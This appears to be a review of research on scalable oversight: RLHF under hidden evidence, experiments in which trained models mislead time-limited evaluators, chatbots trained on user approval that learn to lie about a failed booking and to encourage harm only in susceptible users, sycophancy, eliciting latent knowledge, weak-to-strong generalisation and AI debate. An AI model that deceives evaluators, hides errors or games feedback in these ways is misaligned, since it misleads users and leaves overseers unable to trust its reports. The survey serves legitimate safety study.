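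In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the system was discarding errors. Suppose the evaluator thinks the two cases equally likely. From the evaluator's choices, a learner can infer only that the average return of the two is 11. That is compatible with 11 for both, but also with 31 for the version that discards errors and −9 for the version that doesn't. Even a learner with a perfect model of the evaluator could still settle on the second pair, and it would then teach the system to discard errors. The NumPy example has no such ambiguity, so the learner can recover the true returns.

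Lang and colleagues tested the correction on a simulated evaluator in four settings. Ordinary RLHF chose a wrong policy in all four, and the corrected version chose the right one in three. The corrected version failed in one of the two CUDA settings, as the theory would suggest, and they attribute its success in the other to luck. They also give an example where a return function compatible with the feedback leads to a worse policy than ordinary RLHF does.

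When no ambiguity remains, small errors in modelling the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. But someone has to specify those beliefs, which differ between people, and nobody has a belief about every possible sequence of events inside a complex computer system. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling beliefs about only the few features that matter for reward, or combining cheap evaluations with some expensive ones in which the evaluator sees everything.

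### Evaluators with three minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment with real people, which tested whether training makes wrong answers harder to catch. It used models of 7 billion parameters, far weaker than current ones. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people, who could consult the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

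For the reading task, the researchers trained one model against a reward model fitted to judgements of similar arguments, and another against a reward model fitted to general chatbot preferences. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. They then compared evaluators' verdicts with the known answers.

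| Setting | Wrong outputs approved, before training | After | All verdicts that were wrong, before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

After training, evaluators' overall approval of the model's outputs rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. Lack of effort doesn't explain this, since evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and used the full three minutes on the reading task with both the original and the trained model. On programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, and could pass every test an evaluator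 wrote. In one case, a program that did so passed only 27% of the official tests, while the original model's program passed 58% of them but failed the evaluator's first test.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious problems in the code. During training on the reading task, the software cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the story. The policy usually couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't check its answers, so persuasive arguments were the main thing training could reward.

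Chandna and colleagues then reran the version with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer model that could read it, and asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they used the newer model but left out the same information as before, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as reward rose. Wen's team replied that they had limited the information deliberately, since real evaluators can't read everything either. Chandna's team points out that the original paper doesn't mention this.

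The challenge weakens the original claim a good deal without overturning it. In the original human evaluation, people fell more often for the trained models' wrong answers, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that part. The experiment can't show how often ordinary training produces such models. The reading task also doesn't really test evaluators who know less than the system, because the policy usually saw less of the story in training than the evaluators did when they judged its answers. It is closer to the hidden-evidence case, with the reward model as the evaluator that can't see the evidence. The programming result is less vulnerable to the challenge. The software cut off roughly a third of the problem statements in that experiment, and a tight limit on output length may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun it with longer limits.

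### Training on users' approval

Paid evaluators are at least told to look for the right answer, while users may press a thumbs-up button just because they like what they read. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied how training on such feedback could affect a chatbot, again with models that are now old. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, on approval from users simulated by other language models.

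In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that the users could not see. They tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through. This is deceptive inflation, much like the hidden CUDA failure. In a therapy setting, users saw the whole reply. They wanted encouragement for violence, theft or drug use and rewarded the chatbot for giving it, so more information about the reply would not have changed their ratings.

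Realistically, not every therapy user would reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues made only some of them susceptible. Even when only 2% were, the chatbot learned to identify them from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving appropriate answers to everyone else. The other 98% offer no protection because the chatbot can treat them differently. Suppose harmful encouragement gains 1 point with a susceptible user and loses 1 with anybody else. Encouraging everyone would lower the average by 0.96, so training would discourage it. If the chatbot encourages only the susceptible users, the average rises by 0.02 and no other user's rating counts against the behavior. Paid evaluators are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually has no information about the individual who will judge it.

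Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. When another model vetoed harmful conversations before training, the booking chatbot stopped lying about the ticket and learned to talk users out of the trip instead. Adding standard safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting but improved the chatbot's scores on public safety tests. Similar harmful behaviour appeared in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. All the users were simulated, so the work shows what behaviour training can produce when such users exist but gives little evidence of how common they are.

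Later work supports the general pattern. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, evaluators gave more than 80% of a model's responses the top rating, a 48% increase on the baseline. In the same study's marketplace test, the model used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). Chandna and colleagues, who doubt the evidence on paid evaluators, accept that optimising for user feedback has led to misleading behaviour in released products. Carroll worked on both papers, so the two are not fully independent.

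The most public case of excessive flattery came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes the updated model as so flattering that it became unreliable. OpenAI had already released the update, so its earlier checks either missed the problem or failed to stop the launch.

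The flattery could have had several causes. Ratings from users could have produced it, as they did in the simulations. Judgements from paid evaluators could also have produced it, since Sharma and colleagues, whose work the same paper summarises, found that evaluators in an Anthropic dataset were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. A third possibility is a change in the weight given to each signal, which could have produced the flattery even if nobody's judgements changed. To tell these causes apart, developers would have to retrain the model with one signal altered and everything else the same.

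### What evaluators believe the system can do

An evaluator who sees and understands everything can still give a harmful label if they misjudge the system's abilities. Suppose a self-driving car can take a short road along a cliff or a long road inland, and the evaluator watches it drive the first stretch of each without a mistake. The cliff road is better if the car will keep driving perfectly, but it could be fatal if the car sometimes swerves. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that evaluators' choices depend on how they expect the trained system to behave, including beyond the part they watched.

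Their bound compares the trained policy with the best policy that any set of labels on the same pairs could have produced. Suppose the evaluator misjudges the long-run value of one action in one situation by δ, compared with an ideal belief about the system's abilities. Then

return of trained policy ≥ return of best achievable policy − δ/(1 − γ)

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the next step counts relative to the present one. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because the system may face the same situation again and again. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.5, a single misjudgement can cost up to 5 points. The proof assumes that evaluators compare single actions without random error, that training obeys every label, and that the policy stores each situation separately. The last assumption is far from true of a neural network, where a label about one situation can change behaviour in others.

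The paper extends the bound to several misjudgements by using the largest δ, which makes the bound too low. An evaluator can overrate one action and underrate another in the same situation. If their true values are 0 and 1, and the evaluator overrates the first by 0.6 and underrates the second by 0.6, they appear to be worth 0.6 and 0.4. The evaluator then picks the worse action and loses 1 point per visit, which exceeds the bound of 0.6. Doubling the bound fixes this.

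In simulations on a small grid with a cliff, Dandekar and colleagues varied how often the agent acted at random and how often the evaluator thought it did. When the agent never acted at random, an evaluator who knew this produced an average return of 7.92, while one who expected random moves half the time produced 3.47. When the agent acted at random half the time, the accurate evaluator produced −7.36 and one who expected no random moves produced −8.45. But when 10% of the agent's moves were random, the evaluator who expected none did better than the accurate one (3.11 against 1.47).

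They also tested whether real people's labels depend on such beliefs. One group first watched a simulated car drive well, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. All three groups then chose between faster and more cautious clips of legal driving. After quality checks, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crashes chose the cautious clips more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers given with extremely high confidence. The study is evidence that beliefs influence labels, but it doesn't show that the effect is large in ordinary data collection.

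The proposed remedy is to show evaluators representative samples of the current system's behaviour before they judge it, and to show them new samples as training changes that behaviour. A developer who showed only the successes would bias the labels.

### Would slower or better-informed evaluators be enough?

Giving evaluators more information and more time would largely solve the problem of hidden evidence. In the CUDA example, if the log recorded whether every command had failed, apparent return would equal true return and the problem would disappear. Accuracy in the reading experiment also rose, to 72%, in the rerun that gave both models the full story.

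Telling evaluators to be more suspicious is a poor substitute for showing them more. When the CUDA installation has a 10% chance of success, training produces a system that hides errors if the evaluator's suspicion is below 83%, for a true return of −3.4. Above 83%, the system attempts the installation with logging, for a true return of −2.5. Stopping would return 1, but no level of suspicion leads the system to stop.

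Giving evaluators more time per judgement can also help, even if it yields much less data. In a hundred hours, they can make 2,000 judgements at three minutes each, or 100 at an hour each. Suppose individual judgements vary randomly by 2 points, and the extra time cuts the error that all evaluators share from 1 point to 0.2. The average of the quick judgements will typically be off by 1 point, and the average of the slow ones by less than 0.3. These numbers are invented, and the advantage depends entirely on the extra time reducing the shared error. The Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million for alignment and control research, lists as an open problem whether more time for reflection helps despite the smaller amount of training data.

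The reading task gives some reason to expect that it would, because people working without a time limit produced the correct answers. But careful judgements can lose their value later in training. The task-specific reward model in Wen's experiment learned from evaluators who had no time limit, and training against it still raised the share of wrong verdicts from 42.9% to 58.5%. The reward model was given their verdicts but not the story, so it could not learn to check an answer as they had.

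Giving evaluators more time or information does little to reduce their bias. The simulated therapy users saw the whole reply and rewarded it because they liked it. A second judge with better values can veto some of these ratings, but training can then shift the system towards bad behaviour that this judge fails to recognise, as when the booking chatbot switched from lying to discouragement.

The reply is weakest where the system knows more than the evaluator. Extra hours spent searching forty thousand lines of code for a fault only help someone who would recognise the fault when they reached it. Anyone else needs assistance, perhaps from other models that argue over where the fault lies. If nobody can check the program even with help, its quality depends on what the system learned from programs that people could check.

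## Learning to predict the evaluator instead of the truth

Suppose developers train a system to tell people whether a program is correct. They use only programs short enough for an engineer to judge without a mistake, and they reward every answer that matches the engineer's. Then they ask about a program of forty thousand lines, which is too long for any engineer to judge reliably and has a fault the engineer would miss. The system will call the program faulty if it has learned to report whether programs work, but fine if it has learned to predict the engineer's verdict. Both rules produce the same answers in training and receive the same reward, so developers can't use the reward to determine which one the system has learned.

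*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turned this worry into a research problem. Latent knowledge is information that a system uses in its computation but that its questioners can't observe. Eliciting it means training the system to report it accurately when asked.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system considers many plans for operating the vault, and a part called the predictor forecasts what the security camera will show after each one. The system carries out a plan whose forecast video people would rate highly. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow. One such plan might let a thief cover the camera with a picture of the diamond and take the real one, and the video would look perfect. But a predictor that forecasts this video correctly must somehow have taken the picture into account.

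The developers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train it on scenes simple enough for people to know the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters this training might produce. A direct translator finds where the predictor represents the diamond and puts that into words. A human simulator answers with what a person watching the video would conclude. The two agree on every training scene that people label correctly. If people mislabel a scene, the simulator fits the labels better because it makes the same mistake.

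### Truthful answers and honest answers

Developers want true answers, but a system can only report what its own model of the world makes likely. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with football referees. One referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time about whether a player is offside. When they are wrong, his call is honest but untrue. Another referee has linesmen who are never wrong, but he thinks they have taken bribes and overrules them. His call is also honest but untrue, although he had all the information he needed.

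An answer about some fact Y is truthful if it matches the actual value of Y. It is honest if it is the value that the system's own model makes most probable:

honest answer = the y that maximises P_system(Y = y | what the system observes)

"Belief" here means only a probability in a model, so the definition doesn't depend on whether machines have minds. Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and truthful answers are the same when the system's observations determine the answer and its model of the world is accurate enough. In that case, rewarding true answers also rewards honest ones, if someone can tell which answers are true.

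### What the impossibility theorems assume

Friedl and colleagues describe training with a causal influence diagram, a chart of facts, decisions and scores, with arrows showing which affect which. For the program checker, Y is whether the program is correct, D is the system's answer, E is the engineer's verdict and U is the score. Arrows run into D from whatever the system can observe, and into E from whatever the engineer can observe. U depends on D and E. If the engineer can't observe Y, no arrow runs directly from Y to E, so the score can't depend directly on whether the program is correct.

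The evaluator in this model is honest and rewards answers that match their own best guess:

U = 1 if D is the y that maximises P(Y = y | what the evaluator observes), and 0 otherwise

This formula even gives the evaluator a correct model of the world, which Friedl and colleagues concede is too optimistic.

We assume the system is robustly capable, meaning that it finds the best-scoring policy however conditions change. For example, a weather reporter's wind gauge might jam and always show no wind, while the developers score its answers against a different station. If the reporter is robustly capable and learns of the fault, it stops repeating the gauge's reading and estimates the wind from its other measurements. No real system is this capable, but the assumption rules out incompetence as an explanation for false answers.

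The model also assumes that the system and its developers share concepts, and that answers affect only the score. Sharing concepts makes the developers' task easier, so the negative results don't depend on difficulty translating between human and machine concepts.

### Mistakes that the system can learn

An evaluator's mistake is learnable if, given what the system observes, the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable system is an evaluation simulator, meaning that it gives the answer its evaluator would accept rather than the one it believes.

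Suppose the system detects with certainty that a program is faulty, and engineers approve programs with this kind of fault 70% of the time. Answering "correct" scores 0.7 points on average and answering "faulty" scores 0.3, so the highest-scoring policy is to give the false answer. If engineers approved such programs only 30% of the time, the two averages would swap and the true answer would score higher. Unpredictable errors by the engineers therefore don't favor false answers as long as the right verdict remains more likely than the wrong one. Condorcet's theorem relies on a similar condition.

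The proof is short because the score measures agreement with the evaluator, so a system that maximises the score has to agree. But the result is narrower than its wording suggests, because the full statement in the appendix assumes that the system is optimal under training conditions and so determines its answers only there. Suppose the only learnable mistake engineers make in training is approving faulty programs that have tidy comments. A system could copy that mistake and report its beliefs about everything else. It would score as well in training as a complete simulator of the engineers, yet it could still report other kinds of fault that they miss.

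### Flawless feedback

The main theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, so the engineer judges all 10,000 training programs correctly. An honest system and an evaluation simulator then give the same 10,000 answers and earn the same 10,000 points. As in the two-world argument, more data of the same kind can't separate them. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the engineer errs in some conditions outside training, and training doesn't favour one robustly capable system over another, it may produce the simulator.

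Their proof treats this as a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system remains capable in new conditions but pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one during training. The program checker predicts engineers' verdicts very well and continues to do so on the forty thousand lines. The theorem requires only one program that would fool the engineer, but the harm in practice depends on how often such programs come up and how much they matter.

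The theorem relies heavily on its premise of indifference. In the paper's definition, training is indifferent between two systems if, for all the developers know, it may produce either one. The theorem therefore assumes that training may produce any system with the best possible score, and adds that the simulator has such a score. It doesn't give the probability that training will produce the simulator. A process that produced an honest system 999 times in 1,000 would still satisfy the premise if developers couldn't exclude the remaining case. The theorem is compatible with a risk of 0.1% or 90%, and that difference matters to someone deciding whether to rely on the program checker.

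The abstract makes the broader claim that no feedback-based strategy depending only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest system. This doesn't quite follow. Two systems that behave identically in training earn the same reward, but a learning algorithm might still always arrive at one of them, for example the simpler one. If developers could prove that their algorithm favours the honest system, training would not be indifferent and the theorem would not apply. Researchers have proposed several ways to make training favour the honest system.

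### Would the honest system be simpler?

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. In the vault example, the direct translator looks simpler than the human simulator because it only needs to find the diamond in the predictor's computation, while the simulator has to contain a model of how people reason.

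Christiano and colleagues reply that the comparison can reverse as the predictor grows. The model of human reasoning stays the same size, but the translation may get longer without any obvious limit. If a predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, computing the number of people in a room takes a complicated function. Language models may also be more likely to become simulators because they have already learned to predict what people write, and could reuse that ability to predict an evaluator's verdict.

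Developers could penalise computation instead, since a simulator has to work out what a human would conclude from the video, while a translator can reuse the predictor's work. This fails if imitating people on the training scenes takes little computation. Christiano and colleagues also consider rewarding reporters that read only the early stages of the predictor's computation, because the predictor usually works out where the diamond is before it works out what the camera will show. Their counterexample is a careful thief who disables the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody will notice. Once the camera is disabled, people will believe the diamond is safe whether or not the thief takes it. A reporter rewarded for reading only the early stages could learn to stop at that point and answer that the diamond is safe, before the predictor has worked out whether it is.

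### Checking answers against each other

Consistency checks compare the reporter's answers across many cases. Suppose two almost identical scenes both contain a false picture, but a torn edge reveals it in only one of them. A human simulator reports tampering only in that scene, which ought to make people suspicious. Developers could run the same check with two copies of a faulty program, adding a comment that points out the fault in only one copy.

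A reporter could also learn to tell a consistent false story. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a strategy for doing so always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would establish the truth. However, telling such a story might take more computation than answering honestly, and they call their own argument against consistency checks far from conclusive.

Developers can also find ways to label more cases. One person can tamper with the vault in a way that others would miss, then label the scene correctly because they know what they did. Similarly, an engineer can plant a subtle fault in a program and record it. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer gets these cases wrong. But a reporter that simulates someone who checks every trick a person could think of gets them right, and still misses a trick based on physics that no person knows. Help from other AI systems lets people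 label even more cases, but it doesn't guarantee that they will understand everything the predictor does.

The Alignment Research Center, which published the vault problem, then offered prizes for better ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals, awarded $274,000, and had counterexamples to all the main families of proposals. One prizewinner suggested penalising reporters whose answers change abruptly when the world changes only slightly. Suppose thieves put up their screen a little faster at each attempt. A human simulator reports every theft until the screen goes up between two camera frames, and then suddenly reports that the diamond is safe. The Center's counterexample is a predictor that stores its picture of the world as something like sentences. Inserting the word "not" is then a small change with large consequences, so an honest reporter's answers would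 change abruptly too.

Much like the "may" in the theorem, the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* claims only that failures are possible and does not estimate how likely they are. A proposal that fails in some imaginable predictor might work in every system that anyone builds. In 2021, Christiano gave roughly even odds that a solution exists for the worst case.

### Looking inside the system

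The theorem covers training that depends only on behaviour, so it doesn't apply to feedback based on a system's internal computation. Harris and colleagues cite studies in which researchers predicted from a model's internal states whether a statement was true, even when the model's output was misleading. If such internal signals remain reliable, developers could reward answers that match them. But people would have to check the signals on cases they can judge, and a signal that tracks what people believe would pass the same checks as one that tracks the truth.

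The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* suggests asking why the diamond appears on camera, instead of searching for a representation of the truth. In ordinary scenes, it appears because it is sitting there undisturbed. If a new plan produces the same picture for a different reason, people should investigate. This requires a precise account of what counts as the reason for a network's output. Researchers also need a way to tell harmful causes from harmless new ones, or there will be too many false alarms for the method to be useful.

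Another approach is to train a model to answer honestly on request, then test it on secrets the researchers already know. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a model with a separate honest persona that researchers can switch on. They tested it on an Anthropic model that had learned to use fictional tricks for raising its reward, and the persona detected them with 96% accuracy. When the researchers switched the persona on in an empty conversation and told it to talk about itself, it often admitted to the tricks and sometimes listed them, although they had never trained it to do so. An outside observer could not have seen these tricks, so guessing from surface clues can't explain the whole result. According to the paper, the persona does rely partly on shortcuts, because another model generated its training data. The researchers also tested it only on planted secrets, which doesn't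 show whether it would report something that none of its developers knew.

### Strong models with weak supervisors

A well-known experimental result seems to conflict with the theorem on learnable mistakes. In 2023, Burns and colleagues trained strong language models on labels from weaker ones, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The strong models often outperformed their supervisors, a result they called weak-to-strong generalisation. In the main finding, as summarised in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a GPT-4-level model recovered a substantial fraction of the performance gap between itself and its GPT-2-level supervisor.

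The measure for this is the performance gap recovered:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The student is the strong model after training on the weak labels, and the ceiling is the same model's performance after training on correct labels. A student that is right 75% of the time has recovered half the gap between a supervisor that is right 60% of the time and a ceiling of 90%. A student that copies its supervisor exactly scores zero, and one that does worse has a negative score.

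The correct labels play no part in the student's training. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) gives a typical objective, which is to minimise the average over training examples of

ℓ(ŷ × f(x))

where f(x) is the student's output for input x, ŷ is the weak model's label (+1 or −1), and ℓ is a loss that falls as the two agree more strongly. A student that fitted these labels perfectly would reproduce every mistake in them. Students that outperform their supervisors must therefore fit the labels imperfectly, in a way that leaves out some of the mistakes. The theorem concerns systems that fit their evaluator's judgements as well as possible, so there is no conflict.

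*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism* sorts recent theoretical explanations for this helpful failure by the advantage they give the student. In some, the student can represent more than its supervisor. In others, it has heavier or different regularisation (constraints that discourage a model from fitting every detail), or its training stops before it has absorbed all the supervisor's errors. If early stopping is the reason, a developer who trains the student longer to improve it may instead teach it the errors.

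### Which mistakes the student copies

Scattered mistakes are hard to learn because they follow no rule. A student model that already represents what makes a program work can use that concept to fit most labels and ignore the exceptions. Harris and colleagues describe an experiment by Burns's team that fits this account. Training the strong model on unlabelled material related to the task, before giving it any weak labels, reliably helped it recover the correct answers.

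Systematic errors follow a rule, and a student that learns the rule fits its supervisor's labels better. Suppose a supervisor misjudges 300 of 1,000 programs, with 200 scattered slips and 100 mistakes that come from approving every program that deletes customers who share a name. A student that corrects all the slips but copies the rule is right 90% of the time, compared with 70% for its supervisor. If the ceiling is 100%, the student has recovered 67% of the gap between its supervisor and the ceiling, but has made no progress on the one fault the supervisor can't see. A student can therefore have a high average score and still fail completely on the cases that motivated the experiment.

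Collecting more weak labels doesn't stop a model from learning the evaluator's bias. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in its framework, training on biased weak labels does not give a consistent estimator (one that approaches the target as data grows). Mixing in data from a related task generally doesn't help if that data is also biased. If one source overrates a program by 1 point and the other by half a point, any weighted average of the two ratings is at least half a point too high. Opposite biases could cancel, but developers would need to know their sizes to choose the right weights.

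Students can also end up worse than their supervisors. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that this often happened with ordinary weak-to-strong training when the data distribution shifted. Their remedy, RAVEN, trains the strong model using several weak supervisors and learns how much weight to give each. In tests with images, text and preferences, it beat the alternatives by more than 30% on shifted data and gave more weight to the more accurate supervisors. This approach is less promising when all the supervisors make the same mistake, because none stands out as more reliable.

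These experiments are limited as evidence about human supervision in two ways. Researchers need correct labels to calculate the ceiling, so they can measure the gap recovered only on questions that somebody can already answer. The supervisors are also small models, whose mistakes may be unfamiliar to the student. Language models learn from text full of human mistakes, so a strong student may imitate those more easily.

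### Telling the system how good its evaluator is

Harris and colleagues try to use evaluators' systematic errors instead of hoping that the student ignores them. They attach a description of the evaluator to every training example, such as how readily that evaluator rewards flattery. After training, they give the student a description of an ideal evaluator. Even a student that has learned to simulate evaluators should then give true answers, if it simulates this one correctly.

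In one test, a model with 7 billion parameters judged whether users had added two numbers correctly. Correcting a wrong sum earned 1 point, while agreeing with it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points depending on the evaluator. When training included accurate descriptions of the evaluators and the model was later given a description of a strict one, its rate of wrongful agreement was 21.6%, compared with 47.9% without descriptions. In three of the nine training runs, the model kept flattering users as the original model had. The test was also fairly easy, because the training data already included evaluators for whom correcting a wrong sum earned more than agreeing with it, and their descriptions identified them.

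In the other test, all the training articles had a political slant, and the descriptions named it. When later asked for an unbiased article, the model wrote an even-handed one 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% after training without descriptions. The original model, which had never seen the slanted articles, did so 82.0% of the time, so the descriptions prevented less than half of the drop. Descriptions can also mention only the faults that developers know about. If no engineer realises that programs like B delete customers, the description of the engineer who approved them won't mention it.

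## Debate and decomposition in theory

Developers can change the question that evaluators answer, rather than describe the evaluators to the system. An engineer who can't judge forty thousand lines of code can usually tell whether one line compares the right two values. If developers could reduce the large judgement to small ones like this, an honest evaluator who knows much less than the system might still give correct feedback.

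### Dividing a question into parts

Recursive decomposition divides a question into subquestions, and divides those again until a person can answer each one. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes two such proposals from 2018. In factored cognition, from the research organisation Ought, a person divides a difficult task into subtasks that each take a manageable time. In iterated distillation and amplification, developers train a model to imitate people's judgements, use it to help people answer harder questions, and train again on those answers.

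Sixteen rounds of halving reduce forty thousand lines to single lines, but somebody still has to judge every one. An evaluator who judges single lines correctly 99.9% of the time has a 37% chance of judging a thousand of them without a mistake, and practically no chance with forty thousand.

A program can also fail when each part looks correct. In program B, the routine that deletes repeated names is correct if no two customers share a name, and the routine that loads the list is correct if customers can share names. These assumptions conflict, so the routines fail when combined. To catch this, a decomposition needs a separate claim about whether names can repeat, and someone has to think of including it.

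### The debate game

Debate avoids examining every part. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two models take turns making short statements about a question, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each model has a reason to expose the other's errors.

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, disagree about the customer program. Alice claims that it works, and Bob replies that it loses someone when the list contains two people called Maria Lopez. Alice denies it. Bob asks her what each routine returns for that list, and they narrow their disagreement to one routine, then to one line in it. The engineer reads that line and sees that it compares names instead of account numbers.

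A simple sum shows why an evaluator can settle a long argument by checking one step. Alice claims that six invoices, for 12, 7, 30, 5, 21 and 9 pounds, add up to 94 pounds, but they add up to 84. The rules make her write down the running total after each invoice, and she writes 12, 19, 49, 64, 85 and 94. Bob points to the fourth total. The evaluator sees that 49 plus 5 isn't 64 and rules against Alice without adding up anything else. Alice could have put the error at a different step, but she couldn't have avoided one, because if the last total is wrong, some total must be the first wrong one, and it can't follow from the correct total before it. If every total had been right, Bob would have lost whichever one he pointed to.

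With a million invoices, the evaluator would still check one addition. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues prove a general version in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026). If a calculation consists of s elementary logical steps, the evaluator reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits of the debate: log₂(s) to learn which step Bob disputes, and three for that step's result and its two inputs. For about a million steps, that is 23 bits. The evaluator can't do much better, because answering a question that depends on all n bits of the input requires reading at least log₂(n) bits of the debate.

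Irving and colleagues use complexity classes, which group problems by the resources needed to solve them, to describe which questions debate could settle. Their evaluator works in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. An evaluator who judges answers directly can settle questions in NP, where every "yes" has a proof short enough to check. With two debaters who play optimally, the same evaluator can settle any question in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

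Board games show how debate can help an evaluator judge claims they couldn't check alone. A proof that White can force a win has to cover every possible reply by Black, and there may be far too many to write down. In a debate, Alice plays White and Bob plays Black, and the evaluator only has to recognise who won. But the result is informative only if both play perfectly, since one blunder by the side with the winning position reverses the verdict.

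The PSPACE result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, an evaluator who is right about the final step, and training that produces optimal play. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) worry most about the assumption that one debater will argue for the truth. They point out that Irving and colleagues had already acknowledged that this depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

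Debate repairs the belief link, one of the four between target and policy, by giving the evaluator a question they can answer. It assumes that the report link is sound, meaning that the evaluator reports what they believe. An evaluator who likes Alice's style, or gains from her winning, can still rule for her by accepting that 49 plus 5 is 64.

### Debaters with limited computing power

No real model has unlimited computing power, so in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras restrict both debaters to polynomial time. They model a task as a computation that sometimes consults human judgement, which they treat as a black box whose workings nobody can inspect. Under their assumptions, the evaluator can verify any polynomial-time computation with a constant number of human judgements, however long the computation is.

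The burden falls on the debaters, who must be able to write out their reasoning in full, in steps that a careful person could check one by one. This is easy for a column of invoices. For the customer program, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the theory has a version for that too, which Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) restate in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. At each step Alice gives a probability that the next bit of the computation is 1. A random number then determines the bit, and both debaters contribute to it so that neither can control it. Bob may stop the debate at any step and dispute her probability. The evaluator then collects

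r = 192 d² log 100, where d = 150K rounded up

independent samples of the disputed step, and Alice loses if their average differs from her probability by 1/(4d) or more. K measures how strongly the final answer can respond to small shifts in the human answers.

Even with K = 1, this comes to roughly 20 million judgements of a single step. The number doesn't grow with the length of the computation, but it is large. It comes from a worst-case proof, and a practical version might need far fewer.

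In the theory, the average human answer is correct by definition, so even 20 million samples won't correct an error that most engineers share. A correct verdict also doesn't limit what else a debate conveys. Holland and colleagues show that Alice can use the slack in her probabilities to pass on information about an unrelated matter without losing the debate.

### Obfuscated arguments

Requiring Alice to write out her whole argument gives up the main attraction of recursive debate, where she expands only the parts that Bob disputes. Without that requirement, though, a dishonest Alice can divide her argument so that Bob knows it is wrong but can't find the error.

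The standard example uses prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that 8,633 is prime. If it weren't, it would have a factor between 2 and 92, so she divides that range into seven intervals of thirteen numbers and claims that none of them contains a factor. Six of these claims are true, but the one about 80 to 92 is false because 8,633 is 89 × 97.

Bob can find the factor here by trying each number. If the two primes have hundreds of digits, he has no known way to find them in a reasonable time, and the security of RSA encryption depends on this. Yet the Miller-Rabin test can quickly show that the number isn't prime without revealing a factor. Both debaters then know that Alice's argument has a flaw, but neither can locate it. If Bob has to guess among ten subclaims in each of five rounds, with only one false each time, he reaches the flaw once in 100,000 debates, so training would reward Alice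 for arguing this way.

Bob could win this debate if the rules let him present the Miller-Rabin calculation as an argument of his own. It is more worrying when a model recognises a bad answer from long experience with similar ones and has no calculation to show. Beth Barnes described this problem in 2020, after it appeared in debate experiments. The alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says in its research agenda that theory predicts debate will not converge to approximate honesty unless someone solves the problem.

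### Prover-estimator debate

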